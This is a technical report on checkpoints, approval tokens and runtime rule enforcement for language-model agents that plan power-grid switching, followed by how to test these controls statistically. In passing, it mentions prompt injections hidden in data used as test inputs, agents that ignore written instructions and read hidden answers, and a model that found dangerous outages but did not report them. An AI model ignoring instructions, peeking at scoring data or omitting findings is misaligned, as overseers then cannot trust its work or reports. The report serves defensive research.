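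It is unclear how these two pieces of advice fit together on a power grid. Opening a transmission line is not a low-risk task, so a strict reading would keep agents away from switching even with human approval. A looser reading would let an agent propose a switching plan, since a proposal alone is low-risk, and leave the decision to an operator. Safety would then depend mostly on how good the operator's decision is.

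### When there is no time to ask

There is a strong case for requiring human approval of planned work. A maintenance job can usually wait a few minutes while an operator reviews the plan, and the operator may notice a mismatch with what was intended that every other check has missed. A reviewer who catches only half of the bad plans is still useful, as long as nobody weakens the automatic checks on the assumption that the reviewer will catch whatever they miss.

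Approval can be too slow when it involves many decisions. The operating manual in Wenskovitch and colleagues' study allows 15 minutes to prepare for an outage that would cause dangerously low voltage, and 30 minutes for one that would cause dangerously high voltage. Their participant took about 5 to 10 minutes per scenario on the first attempt without the AI, if the published times are in seconds. That leaves time to approve a plan as a whole. But if an operator had to approve 30 actions separately, and each review took 33 seconds, as on Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, approval would take over 16 minutes.

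Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve each one. Protective equipment, for example, disconnects a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second. Engineers instead approve the rule in advance. They decide which condition triggers which action, test the rule, and let the equipment apply it.

The same method can cover some of a planner's emergency actions. While line 1-3 is out under Plan B, the operator could authorise the system to raise generation at bus 3 by up to 15 MW if either remaining line exceeds 70 MW. If demand then reaches 105 MW, the lines carry 75 MW each, and 5 MW of extra generation brings them back to the limit. The operator has time to consider the intent beforehand, and the gate still checks the action when it happens. This works only for situations someone has foreseen. A broad authorisation such as "do whatever relieves the overload" would allow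 Plan C again.

Every approval step also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. When a line is overloaded, waiting may be worse than a slightly imperfect remedy, so the operator should choose the fallback before the emergency. If approval arrives late, the system should rerun the simulation with new measurements, because the grid may have changed since the simulation the operator approved.

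Mandatory approval makes most sense for plans that disconnect customers, are difficult to undo, or depend on an uncertain reading of the instruction. In those cases, the operator has information the software lacks. For small, reversible adjustments within limits the operator has already set, requesting approval each time adds little information and takes the operator's attention away from harder decisions.

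## Enforcing the approved plan during execution

An operator approves a particular plan for a particular state of the grid. Both can change before the software sends the last command, so a plan that passed every earlier check can still do damage.

### What can change after approval

Suppose the operator approves Plan B, which starts 30 MW of generation at bus 3 and then opens line 1-3. While the generator is starting, a fault takes line 1-2 out of service. If the software now opens line 1-3 as approved, bus 3 loses its connection to bus 1, and 30 MW of generation has to supply 90 MW of demand.

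The planner may also revise the plan after the operator approves it. If the operator approved Plan B and the generator is slow to start, the planner could switch to Plan C and disconnect 30 MW of customers to finish the job.

The command may also differ from the approved one, for instance because the software identifies a line by its position in a list and someone has since added an entry above it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this kind of error in edits to program files. He slightly changed the files before applying 640 edits whose correct results he knew. When edits specified which line numbers to replace, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never changed the wrong place, but they succeeded in only 18% of the disturbed cases and otherwise stopped with an error. A method that tolerated small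 differences but refused ambiguous matches changed the wrong place once in 8,320 trials.

A switching command can include the expected state of the line, as in "open line 1-3, which is closed and carries about 40 MW". The software would reject the command if the measurements didn't match. A rejection causes some delay, but the operator can see it and respond. Without this check, a command that opens the wrong line may go unnoticed until an alarm sounds.

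### A checkpoint the planner cannot avoid

To enforce the approved plan, engineers put a checkpoint between the planner and the equipment. The planner has no passwords or keys for the equipment, so it can only submit requests. For each request, the checkpoint does the following:

1. It compares the request with the approved plan, including the device, the values and the position in the sequence.
2. It reads fresh measurements and repeats the simulation from the current state of the grid.
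3. It marks the approval for that step as used and sends the command.
4. It waits until measurements confirm the effect before it accepts the next request.

If any step fails, the checkpoint sends nothing further from the plan and starts a fallback that engineers have prepared.

Mylonas and colleagues built the approval part of this into their assistant for the Greek transmission network. When the language model proposes an action that needs approval, the software issues an electronic ticket, called a token, and suspends the action. The token is valid for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of values. It expires after 300 seconds by default and works only once, even if two copies arrive at the same moment. The operator approves the action in a separate step on the screen, so no text in the conversation can count as approval.

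Each approval works only once because three uses of an approval to disconnect 10 MW of customers would disconnect 30 MW. It also fixes the values, so that a planner can't obtain approval for 10 MW and then request 30 MW. The expiry time limits how much the grid can change between approval and execution, but 300 seconds is too short for a switching job that lasts an hour. For such a job, the operator could approve the whole plan with a longer expiry, with each step usable once. The checkpoint would then rely on the repeated simulation to catch changes in the grid.

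The checkpoint can't enforce the approved plan if the planner has another route to the equipment. A planner that can run code on a computer where someone has stored the control system's password has credentials for that system, even if its designers meant it to have none. The checkpoint can also fail, so operators need a manual way to control the equipment that does not depend on it.

Choosing the fallback is harder on a grid than in an office, because stopping partway through a plan can leave the grid in an unsafe state. Plan B can stop safely after its first step, because the generator is then running, line 1-3 is still closed, and no line carries more than 40 MW. If the steps were reversed, stopping after the first would be unsafe, because two lines would carry 90 MW each. An operator choosing between two plans should therefore prefer one that can stop safely after any step.

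### Simplex, shields and data-centre cooling

Engineers used this design long before language models. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the simplex architecture, which lets engineers use complex control software without proving it correct. The complex controller normally runs the equipment. A simple, thoroughly verified controller is the backup, and a small decision program switches to it when necessary. Sha's standard example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

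The decision program must hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back within limits. Suppose line 1-3 is out under Plan B, and the only fallback is to raise generation at bus 3 by up to 15 MW. Each remaining line carries the demand at bus 3 minus the generation there. With all 45 MW of generation at bus 3 running, the lines stay within 70 MW only if demand is at most 115 MW. The decision program has to hand over well before demand reaches that level, because generators take time to increase their output.

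In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns to control something by trial and error. They calculated a "shield" from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. A shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe. If the model is right, the shield also ensures that every action it allows leaves a safe action for the next step. A gate that simulates only the next state doesn't ensure this, so it could let a planner use up the last spare generation an hour before the evening peak.

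DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres, described in August 2018, is an early industrial example of checking an AI's actions before they are carried out. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose settings it predicted would save energy. DeepMind's software discarded settings that broke the operators' safety limits or in which the AI had low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could take back control at any time, which returned the cooling to its conventional rules. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. The task was easier than grid switching, because a building warms up over minutes, whereas opening a line changes the flows on other lines almost at once.

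### Four rules on the Greek grid

The Greek study, from September 2026, is the most thorough test of this kind of enforcement on a transmission network model. The assistant answers operators' questions, runs simulations and starts forecasts, but it cannot switch anything. Software outside the language model enforces four rules:

- only tools on an approved list can run;
- the model gets at most five steps per request;
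- no tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval;
- every number in the results comes from a calculation or from the checked request.

The software enforces the last rule by having the model write a reference such as "F1" in place of each number, then replacing the reference with the value, its unit and its time. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the whole answer and shows a standard summary instead.

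Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on each of four language models, 1,416 runs in total. The tasks included malformed requests, missing data, reused approval tokens and instructions hidden in the data. No run broke any of the rules, although the models' success rates varied from 90% to 94% of tasks. Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while a typical answer took about two seconds.

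They also switched off one protection at a time, using the smallest of the four models.

| Protection removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Check on the form of requests | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through |
| List of approved tools | All 9 attempts to use an unlisted tool got past the check |
| Approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Limit on steps | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and one made 14 calls |

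With the whole layer removed, the same model again carried out all 45 actions without authorization. The calculations supported every number in only 39% of its answers.

The 45 out of 45 result was almost guaranteed, because the tasks asked for those actions and, without the layer, the software ran whatever the model requested. It does show that this model provided no safeguard of its own, though stronger models might. The 1,416 runs without a breach are also less impressive than they look, because ordinary code enforces the rules, and only a bug or a way around the code could have caused a breach. They are good evidence that the code works, including against the attacks the researchers thought of. The paper's lower bound of 99.8% compliance applies to repeated runs of these tasks, not to a control room.

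The actions that needed approval were simulating line outages and starting forecasts, which are far less consequential than opening a line. A test program played the operator and approved the requests, so the study did not measure how well people make these decisions.

The rules also don't ensure that an approved action is the right one. Plan C, for example, would satisfy all four rules once an operator had approved it. In a separate set of 590 runs, 60 were ordinary requests for an action that needed approval. In three of those 60, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the task had asked for two. Those proposals broke no rule, and if an operator had approved them, the software would have allowed only the wrong action. In 11 of 310 analysis runs, the model chose the wrong data, hour or number of records, so the figures it reported were genuine but answered a different question.

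### Rules on actions, rules on sequences and early warnings

Researchers have built more general enforcement tools for language-model agents, mostly for settings outside infrastructure. These tools differ in what they examine and how early they can intervene.

In *AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. For a grid, the trigger could be a request to open a line, the condition could be a predicted flow above 70 MW on any other line, and the response could be a question to the operator. These rules are easy to read and suit limits on single actions.

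Some limits involve several actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can require one action to come before or after another and can refer to the results of earlier actions. One rule lets a shop-assistant agent open an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. The "until" rule for the three-bus job, which keeps line 1-3 closed until the generation is running, is of the same kind.

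Agent-C translates the rules and the record of past actions into logic. Each time the model proposes an action, a solver tests whether

(record including the new action) ∧ (rules)

is satisfiable, meaning that there is still some way to finish without breaking a rule. If there isn't, the agent can't take the action. Kamath and colleagues prove that every action Agent-C releases passes this test and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules.

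The proof has two gaps that matter for a grid. A rule such as "after the crew earths the line, someone removes the earth" stays satisfiable until the run ends, because the removal can always come later. If an error stops the run before the removal, the earth stays on. Kamath and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the data that the rules refer to. On a grid, customer demand changes all the time, so a condition that was true when the solver tested it can be false by the time the switch opens.

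*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) aims to give a warning before an agent proposes a forbidden action. The software describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. It uses recordings of earlier runs to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. It then calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe, starting from its current situation, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

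For example, suppose line 1-3 is out and the other two lines are heavily loaded. Every five minutes there is a 5% chance of an overload, a 20% chance that the crew finishes and the line returns to service, and a 75% chance that nothing changes. The chance h of finishing without an overload satisfies

h = 0.20 + 0.75h,

so h is 80%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% intervenes now, and one with a threshold of 70% does not.

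In simulated driving, a threshold of 30% caused no false alarms on the safe runs and provided up to 15.84 seconds of warning, though only 0.01 seconds in one scenario. A threshold of 70% provided up to 38.66 seconds but raised an alarm on every safe run. In household tasks, stopping the agent whenever the estimate fell below 90% cut the share of unsafe runs from 41% to 3%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 59% to 10%. Asking the agent to reconsider worked better, with 14% of runs unsafe and 48% of tasks completed.

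Althoubi's narrower verifier checks whether a computer command is grammatical, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options given, but not whether the command is a good idea. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and rejected 10% of the valid ones. All the false rejections came from the check on options, because the verifier's list of valid options was incomplete. Without that check, it rejected no valid commands but caught only half of the invalid ones.

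| Method | What it guarantees | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No formal guarantee, according to Kamath and colleagues | 23% more time per task |
| Agent-C | No released action makes the rules impossible to satisfy | 44% more time per task |
| ProbGuard | None in these tests, which used too few recordings for its statistical guarantee | Up to 50 ms per check for household tasks, about 100 ms for driving |
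| Althoubi's verifier | Its checks of grammar and program names reject no valid, complete command | 2.55 ms per command |

The first two drawbacks come from Kamath and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on customer-service tasks. In those tests, the agent kept to the policy in 82% of runs with AgentSpec, averaged over three open-weight models, and in all runs with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's developers might have got better results with it. Agent-C's 100% follows largely from its design, since its rules encode the same policy that the runs are scored against.

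A control room could combine these methods, but it would still need the power-flow simulation. A check like Althoubi's takes little enough computation to run on every command, and rules on sequences suit switching procedures, which are mostly about the order of steps. A learned early warning is better used to alert the operator than to release or block a command. ProbGuard learned each scenario from 30 recordings, and that many recordings of normal operation would contain almost no information about a rare fault.

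### What happens to the task when a check blocks an action

A checkpoint that blocks every unsafe command can still leave the maintenance job undone. The safe success rate measures both problems together, as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. For n tasks,

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(1 − vᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i correctly and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is 1 if it breaks at least one rule along the way. If an agent completes seven tasks out of ten but breaks a rule in three of the seven, its safe success rate is 40%. A gate that rejects everything scores zero.

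Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers under written policies. They tested two small open-weight models, each in three versions, over 2,970 runs. One version acted without any check. In the other two, the same model also planned each action and judged it before it ran. One of these judged by general principles, and the other had the policy's safety rules in its instructions. If the judge rejected an action, the agent could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

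In its best setting, the check intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. The table gives the safe success rates.

| Model and tasks | No check | Check by general principles | Check with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

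With a check in place, the rate was below 5% in seven of the eight settings. After a rejection, the agents seldom found an acceptable way to finish. They often got stuck, and many of the tasks they did complete still involved a violation.

Part of the gap between 94% and 5% arises because the first figure counts actions and the second counts whole tasks, and one missed violation spoils a task. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions during a task and a check has a 94% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all ten is about 54%. The models were also poor at the tasks themselves, completing only 5% to 29% even without a check, and nearly all of those runs broke a rule.

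In every row of the table, the safe success rate with a check was at least as high as without one, although the title suggests that checking reduces success. Checking clearly required more computing, since the checked agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Dantas and colleagues rank the low rate of safe completion among the most important findings in their review, but warn that it comes from a single study and needs replication.

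Kamath and colleagues got a much more encouraging result on the same benchmark. Their "utility" measure is also the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and within the policy, and Agent-C raised it for every model they tested. On shop tasks, it rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. On airline tasks, it rose from 42.0% to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5. The two studies used different models and judged violations differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

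One likely reason for the better result is that Agent-C, when used with open-weight models, can correct a violation while the model is generating its output. It goes back to the point where the violation arose and has the model generate different continuations until one gives an action that the rules allow, much as a shield replaces an unsafe action. The first action the agent submits is therefore already permitted, so the agent never has to recover from a refusal. A check that only blocks an action leaves the model to work out what was wrong and what to do instead.

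Kamath and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, a small model, suggest that the permitted alternative accounts for only part of the gain.

| Qwen3-8B agent | Safe success, shop | Safe success, airline |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 11% | 12% |
| A language model judges actions by the policy | 7% | 17% |
| Agent-C rejects the action and asks again | 37% | 37% |
| Agent-C finds a permitted alternative | 42% | 39% |

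Agent-C achieved most of the improvement just by rejecting actions and asking again. The language-model judge, which is closer to the check in *The Verifier Tax*, helped a little on airline tasks but made results worse on shop tasks. The accuracy of the check may therefore matter more than supplying an alternative action. An agent can work with a refusal if it is correct, but otherwise the agent looks for a fault that doesn't exist.

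Offering alternatives is riskier on a grid than in a shop. If the rules allow a planner to disconnect customers, the nearest permitted alternative to Plan A may be Plan C. An alternative is a new action, so it needs a new approval. A token tied to the exact action prevents the old approval from being used for the new one.

### After the command

After a command goes out, the checkpoint can compare the result with the simulation's prediction. After the first step of Plan B, line 1-3 should carry 40 MW and the other lines 20 MW each. If the meters show 50 MW on line 1-3 and 25 MW on each of the others, the generator is probably delivering 15 MW instead of 30, and line 1-3 has to stay closed. Xia's gate makes the same comparison after small trial actions, before most of the change has taken place.

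At the end of the plan, the final state should be checked against the operator's intent as well as the prediction. For this job, the intent is that line 1-3 is open and every customer still has power. Checking only that the line is open would miss a customer the software had disconnected by mistake.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that AI agents had made in simulated customer-service and computer tasks, restored the situation right after each error, and had 12 language models continue from there. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the benchmark's own test of success had left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment.

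The agents were also poor at repairing the damage. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs. A full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving other protected data intact, finishing the task and, if there was a user, telling them about the error. Telling the models that there was an error, or even which action had caused it, made almost no difference for most of them. Repair instructions helped more, raising GPT-6.1-sol's rate to 27%. In one group of tasks, agents corrected the error with the help of instructions in 84 runs but later reversed the correction in 13 of them.

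These results are another reason to prepare and simulate the undo sequence before a plan starts rather than expect the planner to improvise one. Automatic undoing also needs a trigger. As Althoubi points out, software that undoes an action only after an error message will never undo one that went wrong without producing one, so a mismatch in the measurements has to count as an error too.

Some actions can't be undone. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors had no possible repair, and they could not find one for another 57. In the nine cases where they could pinpoint when repair became impossible, the mistaken action itself made it so. A plan should therefore delay any step that can't be undone, such as cutting power to a factory, for as long as is safe, with a new simulation and approval immediately before it.

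## Measuring whether the checks work

Most published experiments test one check at a time, but an operator depends on the whole chain from the instruction to the equipment. Even if each check does well separately, the chain may not, because several checks can miss the same error. Plan C, for example, passes both the plan checker and the simulation gate if the specification leaves out the customers.

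### A test of the whole chain

A good planner makes too few mistakes to show whether the checks would catch them, so the testers have to supply the mistakes. They can do this in five steps:

1. Experienced operators write realistic instructions and record what each one means, including the limits that go without saying.
2. The testers plant errors at every link of the chain, sometimes one at a time and sometimes together, and leave many cases free of errors.
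3. They keep the true state of the simulated grid in a separate model that neither the planner nor the gate can read.
4. They run the same cases with all the checks, with none, and with each check removed in turn.
5. They score each run by what happened in the true model and ignore the planner's account of it.

For the three-bus job, the operators would mark Plan B as acceptable and Plans A and C as unacceptable. Two operators should do this separately. If they disagree, for example about the factory with the interruptible contract, the instruction is ambiguous and the correct response is to ask for clarification. Without such cases in the test, a system that always guesses could get full marks.

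The table gives one planted error for each link.

| Link | Planted error | What happens if no check catches it | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to specification | The clause about customers is missing | Plan C passes and 30 MW of customers lose power | Operator's review |
| Specification to plan | The two steps of Plan B are reversed | Two lines carry 90 MW each | Plan check or simulation |
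| Plan to action | The generator at bus 3 does not start, and the software continues | Two lines carry 90 MW each | Measurement before the next command |
| Action to effect | The meters report 60 MW of demand instead of 90 MW | Plan A passes and two lines carry 90 MW each | Reading from an independent meter |

Xia's hidden-truth feeder keeps the true state away from the gate. Language-model agents need stricter separation, because an agent that can read files might find the answers. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, removes the answers and scoring code from each task and runs the agent in a sandbox, because an agent can ignore a written instruction not to look. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) also has testers fix the pass criteria and hidden operating points before the first run, so that they can't adjust the criteria after seeing the results.

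Testers also need a rule for when to repeat a failed run. They can repeat it if the network connection drops, but not if the agent gives a bad answer. Trashchenkov points out that repeating bad runs would turn the score into the best of several attempts.

The runs without any checks serve as a control. If a planted error does no harm when every check is off, that case can't show that the checks prevent harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly asks testers of AI models to first try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, because a method that misses the ability there can't be relied on to find it in other models.

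Removing the checks one at a time shows what each adds to the others. Suppose 100 planted errors all cause harm with no checks, 30 cause harm with only the simulation gate, and 40 cause harm with only the operator's approval. If the two checks missed errors independently, about 12 would get past both. If the test finds that 25 do, the checks mostly miss the same errors. The operator's approval stops 60 errors by itself but only 5 of the 30 that the gate misses.

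### Scoring safe but unfaithful plans

A scoring program that tests only physical limits counts both Plan C and doing nothing as successes. It must therefore also test plans against the recorded meaning of the instruction, and report separately how many safe but unfaithful plans the checks let through. The safe success rate can cover part of this if "completed correctly" includes the unstated limits.

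Testers can check whether a gate uses the operator's instruction by submitting the same plan with two different instructions. For example, they can submit Plan C once with "without cutting off any customer" and once with "you may disconnect up to 30 MW". The grid and the predicted flows stay the same, but the gate should block the plan under the first instruction and allow it under the second. A gate that doesn't use the instruction will give the same result both times, so one of its results will be wrong.

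The scoring program can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, agents had to work out which section of a network had a fault, and three different agents named the same section. They were right, but the program marked them wrong because an off-by-one error had placed a fault indicator on the wrong side of the fault. The benchmark's self-check missed the error because its reference answers came from the same code.

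When every agent fails a task in the same way, Trashchenkov first checks the task or the scoring program for faults. This works less well on hard tasks, where the difficulty alone may make every agent fail. Answers worked out by hand are a better safeguard, but they take effort, and only three of the benchmark's 41 types of task had them.

### What current benchmarks measure

*ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the benchmark closest to testing fidelity, with 121 requests that experts paired with correct code. The model has to turn each request into a problem for an optimiser that sets generator outputs at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. Some requests state the change outright, such as a 10% increase in demand at one bus. Others only imply it. If a request describes a heatwave that makes lines sag, for example, the model should lower the lines' limits.

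In tests by Shen and colleagues, leading models got less than 30% of the requests right, although they score above 90% on general optimisation benchmarks. A wrong answer can come from misunderstanding the request or from writing faulty code, so the score reflects coding ability as well as fidelity to the operator's intent. The tests cover only the translation of requests, not whether a later check would catch a bad translation.

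*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from some of the researchers behind the Greek grid assistant, tests whether agents can support their claims with evidence. On a 39-bus grid, an agent has to find the most dangerous pairs of line outages. It may simulate 80 of the 1,035 pairs and report 20. A hidden program calculates the true ranking and credits a reported pair only if the log shows that the agent simulated it.

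GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs of line outages on average, compared with 8% for random choice. A simple script that picked pairs of already heavily loaded lines found 52%. Another model, Command-R, found 13% but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs, so it got credit for 2%. Scoring only the final answers would not have shown that Command-R found dangerous outages and didn't report them.

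Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous outages missing from the agent's supported report. The measure is sensible but hard to interpret in this test, which counts 52 outages as dangerous and allows an agent to report at most 20. Even a perfect agent would therefore have a false-safe rate of 62%.

Trashchenkov's benchmark covers 41 types of engineering problem, such as calculating fault currents, setting protective relays and scheduling generators. A program checks each solution by recalculating the physics and ignores the agent's explanation. The best agent found an optimal solution to all 41 newly generated cases, and another running GPT-5.5 did so for 40. Cheaper models were much less reliable. Results also depended on the software around the model: GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 with one agent program and 0.44 with another. Each task lists the limits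 that the solution must respect, so agents never have to infer what an operator wants but hasn't stated.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 300 questions about synthetic records from 761 devices. The agent has to find the right inspection reports, rules and hourly measurements, then calculate an answer. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest average score across three types of question, at 74.2%, but answered only 48.7% of the questions that compare several devices correctly. On those questions, Kimi-K3 retrieved about two thirds of the evidence it needed but answered only 2.7% correctly, so its main weakness was using the evidence. The benchmark involves no actions.

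The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the simulated environment, and measure the effect. Testers need this method to remove one check at a time. Users can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. The July announcement gives no results.

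| Benchmark | Fidelity to an instruction | Engineering skill | Whether a gate catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProOPF | Yes, in translation | Yes | No |
| PowerAgentBench-SS | No | Yes | No |
| Power Systems Agent Benchmark | No | Yes | No |
| PowerBench | No | Yes, in analysing records | No |
| Stormbreaker | If users build such a test | Yes | If users build such a test |

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions with deliberate attacks ended with a simulated nuclear plant losing a safety function.

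*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) ranks benchmarks for communication networks by realism, from fixed text questions, through sandboxes where the agent can act, to live test networks. A high score on text questions shows only that a model can write plausible operational text. Agents scored much lower in early results on ITBench, which uses realistic IT scenarios, completing 13.8% of tasks in keeping services running and 25.2% of security and compliance tasks.

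Newer models would probably do better on most of these tests, but higher scores would still be little evidence that the checks around a planner work. No published study seems to have run all five steps of the procedure for a control room.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a check makes an error in a share p of cases. The chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

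(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A check with an error rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors in the test.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 41 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even with a perfect score on Trashchenkov's 41 fresh cases, the failure rate on similar problems could therefore still be as high as 7%, if we treat the cases as a random sample.

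A single error in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. With one error, 500 trials support a rate below about 0.95%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

Only trials in which the error could have happened count towards n, so for the unsafe-approval rate, n is the number of trials with an unsafe action. If only half of 500 trials involve unsafe actions, n is 250 and the bound is 1.2%. TwinGridShield's result of zero followed from the design of its test, so it doesn't support any bound.

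Small tests often miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 59% chance of completing a 520-case test without a failure. For a system that fails once in 10,000 cases, the chance is 95%, so a test with no failures hardly distinguishes it from a perfect system.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more trials than bounding the error rate of one. To detect a drop in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, testers need about 3,700 independent trials of each version. Replaying the same plans with and without a gate takes fewer trials, because the results differ only where the gate intervenes.

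Testing the gate with planted unsafe plans makes it possible to bound the overall risk with far fewer test jobs. Suppose the planner produces no unsafe plans in 300 ordinary jobs, which bounds its rate of unsafe plans at 1%, and the gate blocks all of 500 planted unsafe plans, which bounds its unsafe-approval rate at 0.6%. Multiplying the two gives 0.006%, or about 1 job in 17,000. Testing the planner and gate together would take about 50,000 jobs without an unsafe approval to establish the same bound. Each of the two separate bounds has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The calculation is valid only if the planted plans resemble the planner's own unsafe plans and arise in similar conditions. If bad meter data causes most of the planner's mistakes, testing the gate with good data will make the overall risk look far too small.

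Published results should give the counts as well as the percentages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate reported as 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials would also be reported as 0% if rounded to the nearest whole percent.

### Repeated cases and untested conditions

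If the gate is ordinary software and receives the same plan and measurements each time, running one case 500 times gives the same answer 500 times, and the last 499 runs add no information about the gate. A language model's answers may vary, so repeated runs show how consistent it is on that case, but not how it handles other instructions.

A common correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

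where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same case tend to agree. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0. If they always have the same outcome, ρ is 1.

Suppose testers run 50 cases ten times each and see no failures. If the correlation between runs of the same case (ρ) is 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to about 91 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 3.3%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 50 trials and the bound is 6%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure.

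The same problem affects tests with a human attacker. If an attacker sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different attacker or random seed.

Even thousands of independent trials don't show how a plan performs under conditions they did not sample. Suppose Plan B works when demand at bus 3 is 80 to 90 MW but overloads two lines at 105 MW. If every test uses a demand of 80 to 90 MW, no number of tests will reveal the overload. Kaur makes the more general point that, without an assumption connecting test conditions to real ones, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the real failure rate.

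Xia sampled midday conditions, with load at 30–65% of its peak and fairly strong sun. The resulting error rates may be good estimates for similar hours on that feeder, but they don't cover a winter evening with heavy demand and no solar output.

Random sampling also leaves rare conditions with too few trials. If storms make up 1% of operating hours, 5,000 random trials include about 50 storms, and seeing no failures in those 50 shows only that the failure rate during storms is below about 6%. It is better to test storms, maintenance periods and communication failures in separate groups, with enough trials in each, and to report each group's result. An average can then weight the groups by how often those conditions occur, but operators should also see the result for the worst group.

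### When most blocks are false alarms

The unsafe-approval and false-rejection rates don't determine how often a block is correct. That also depends on how often the planner proposes something unsafe. Let u be the share of requests that are unsafe, a the unsafe-approval rate and f the false-rejection rate. The share of blocks that are false alarms is

f(1 − u) / [f(1 − u) + (1 − a)u].

Xia deliberately made about half the requests unsafe. The independent gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under false telemetry and rejected 22% of safe ones with sound data. The table applies both rates to 10,000 requests, but only as an illustration, since the rates come from different conditions. The last two columns use a false-rejection rate of 1%, which is closer to what the gate's meter check achieved on safe requests further from the voltage limit.

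| Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests blocked at 22% | Share of blocks that are false alarms | Safe requests blocked at 1% | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,845 | 1,100 | 19% | 50 | 1% |
| 100 | 97 | 2,178 | 96% | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | about 10 | 2,198 | 99.6% | 100 | 91% |

If 10 in 10,000 requests are unsafe, an operator who overrode every block would be right 91% of the time even with the better gate, but would release nearly every unsafe request. To keep false alarms below half of all blocks, the gate would have to wrongly reject less than about 0.1% of safe requests. Showing that it does so would take about 3,000 safe trials with no rejections.

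If the planner improves and proposes fewer unsafe actions while the gate stays the same, a larger share of the gate's blocks will be false alarms, even though the system as a whole is safer. Operators may conclude that the gate has become less useful. They could judge a block better if the gate showed which limit the action was predicted to violate and by how much.

The false-alarm share measured on a benchmark doesn't apply to a control room, because the benchmark's designers chose how many requests would be unsafe. The two error rates transfer better, but they still depend on how difficult the cases are.

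### How strong the evidence is

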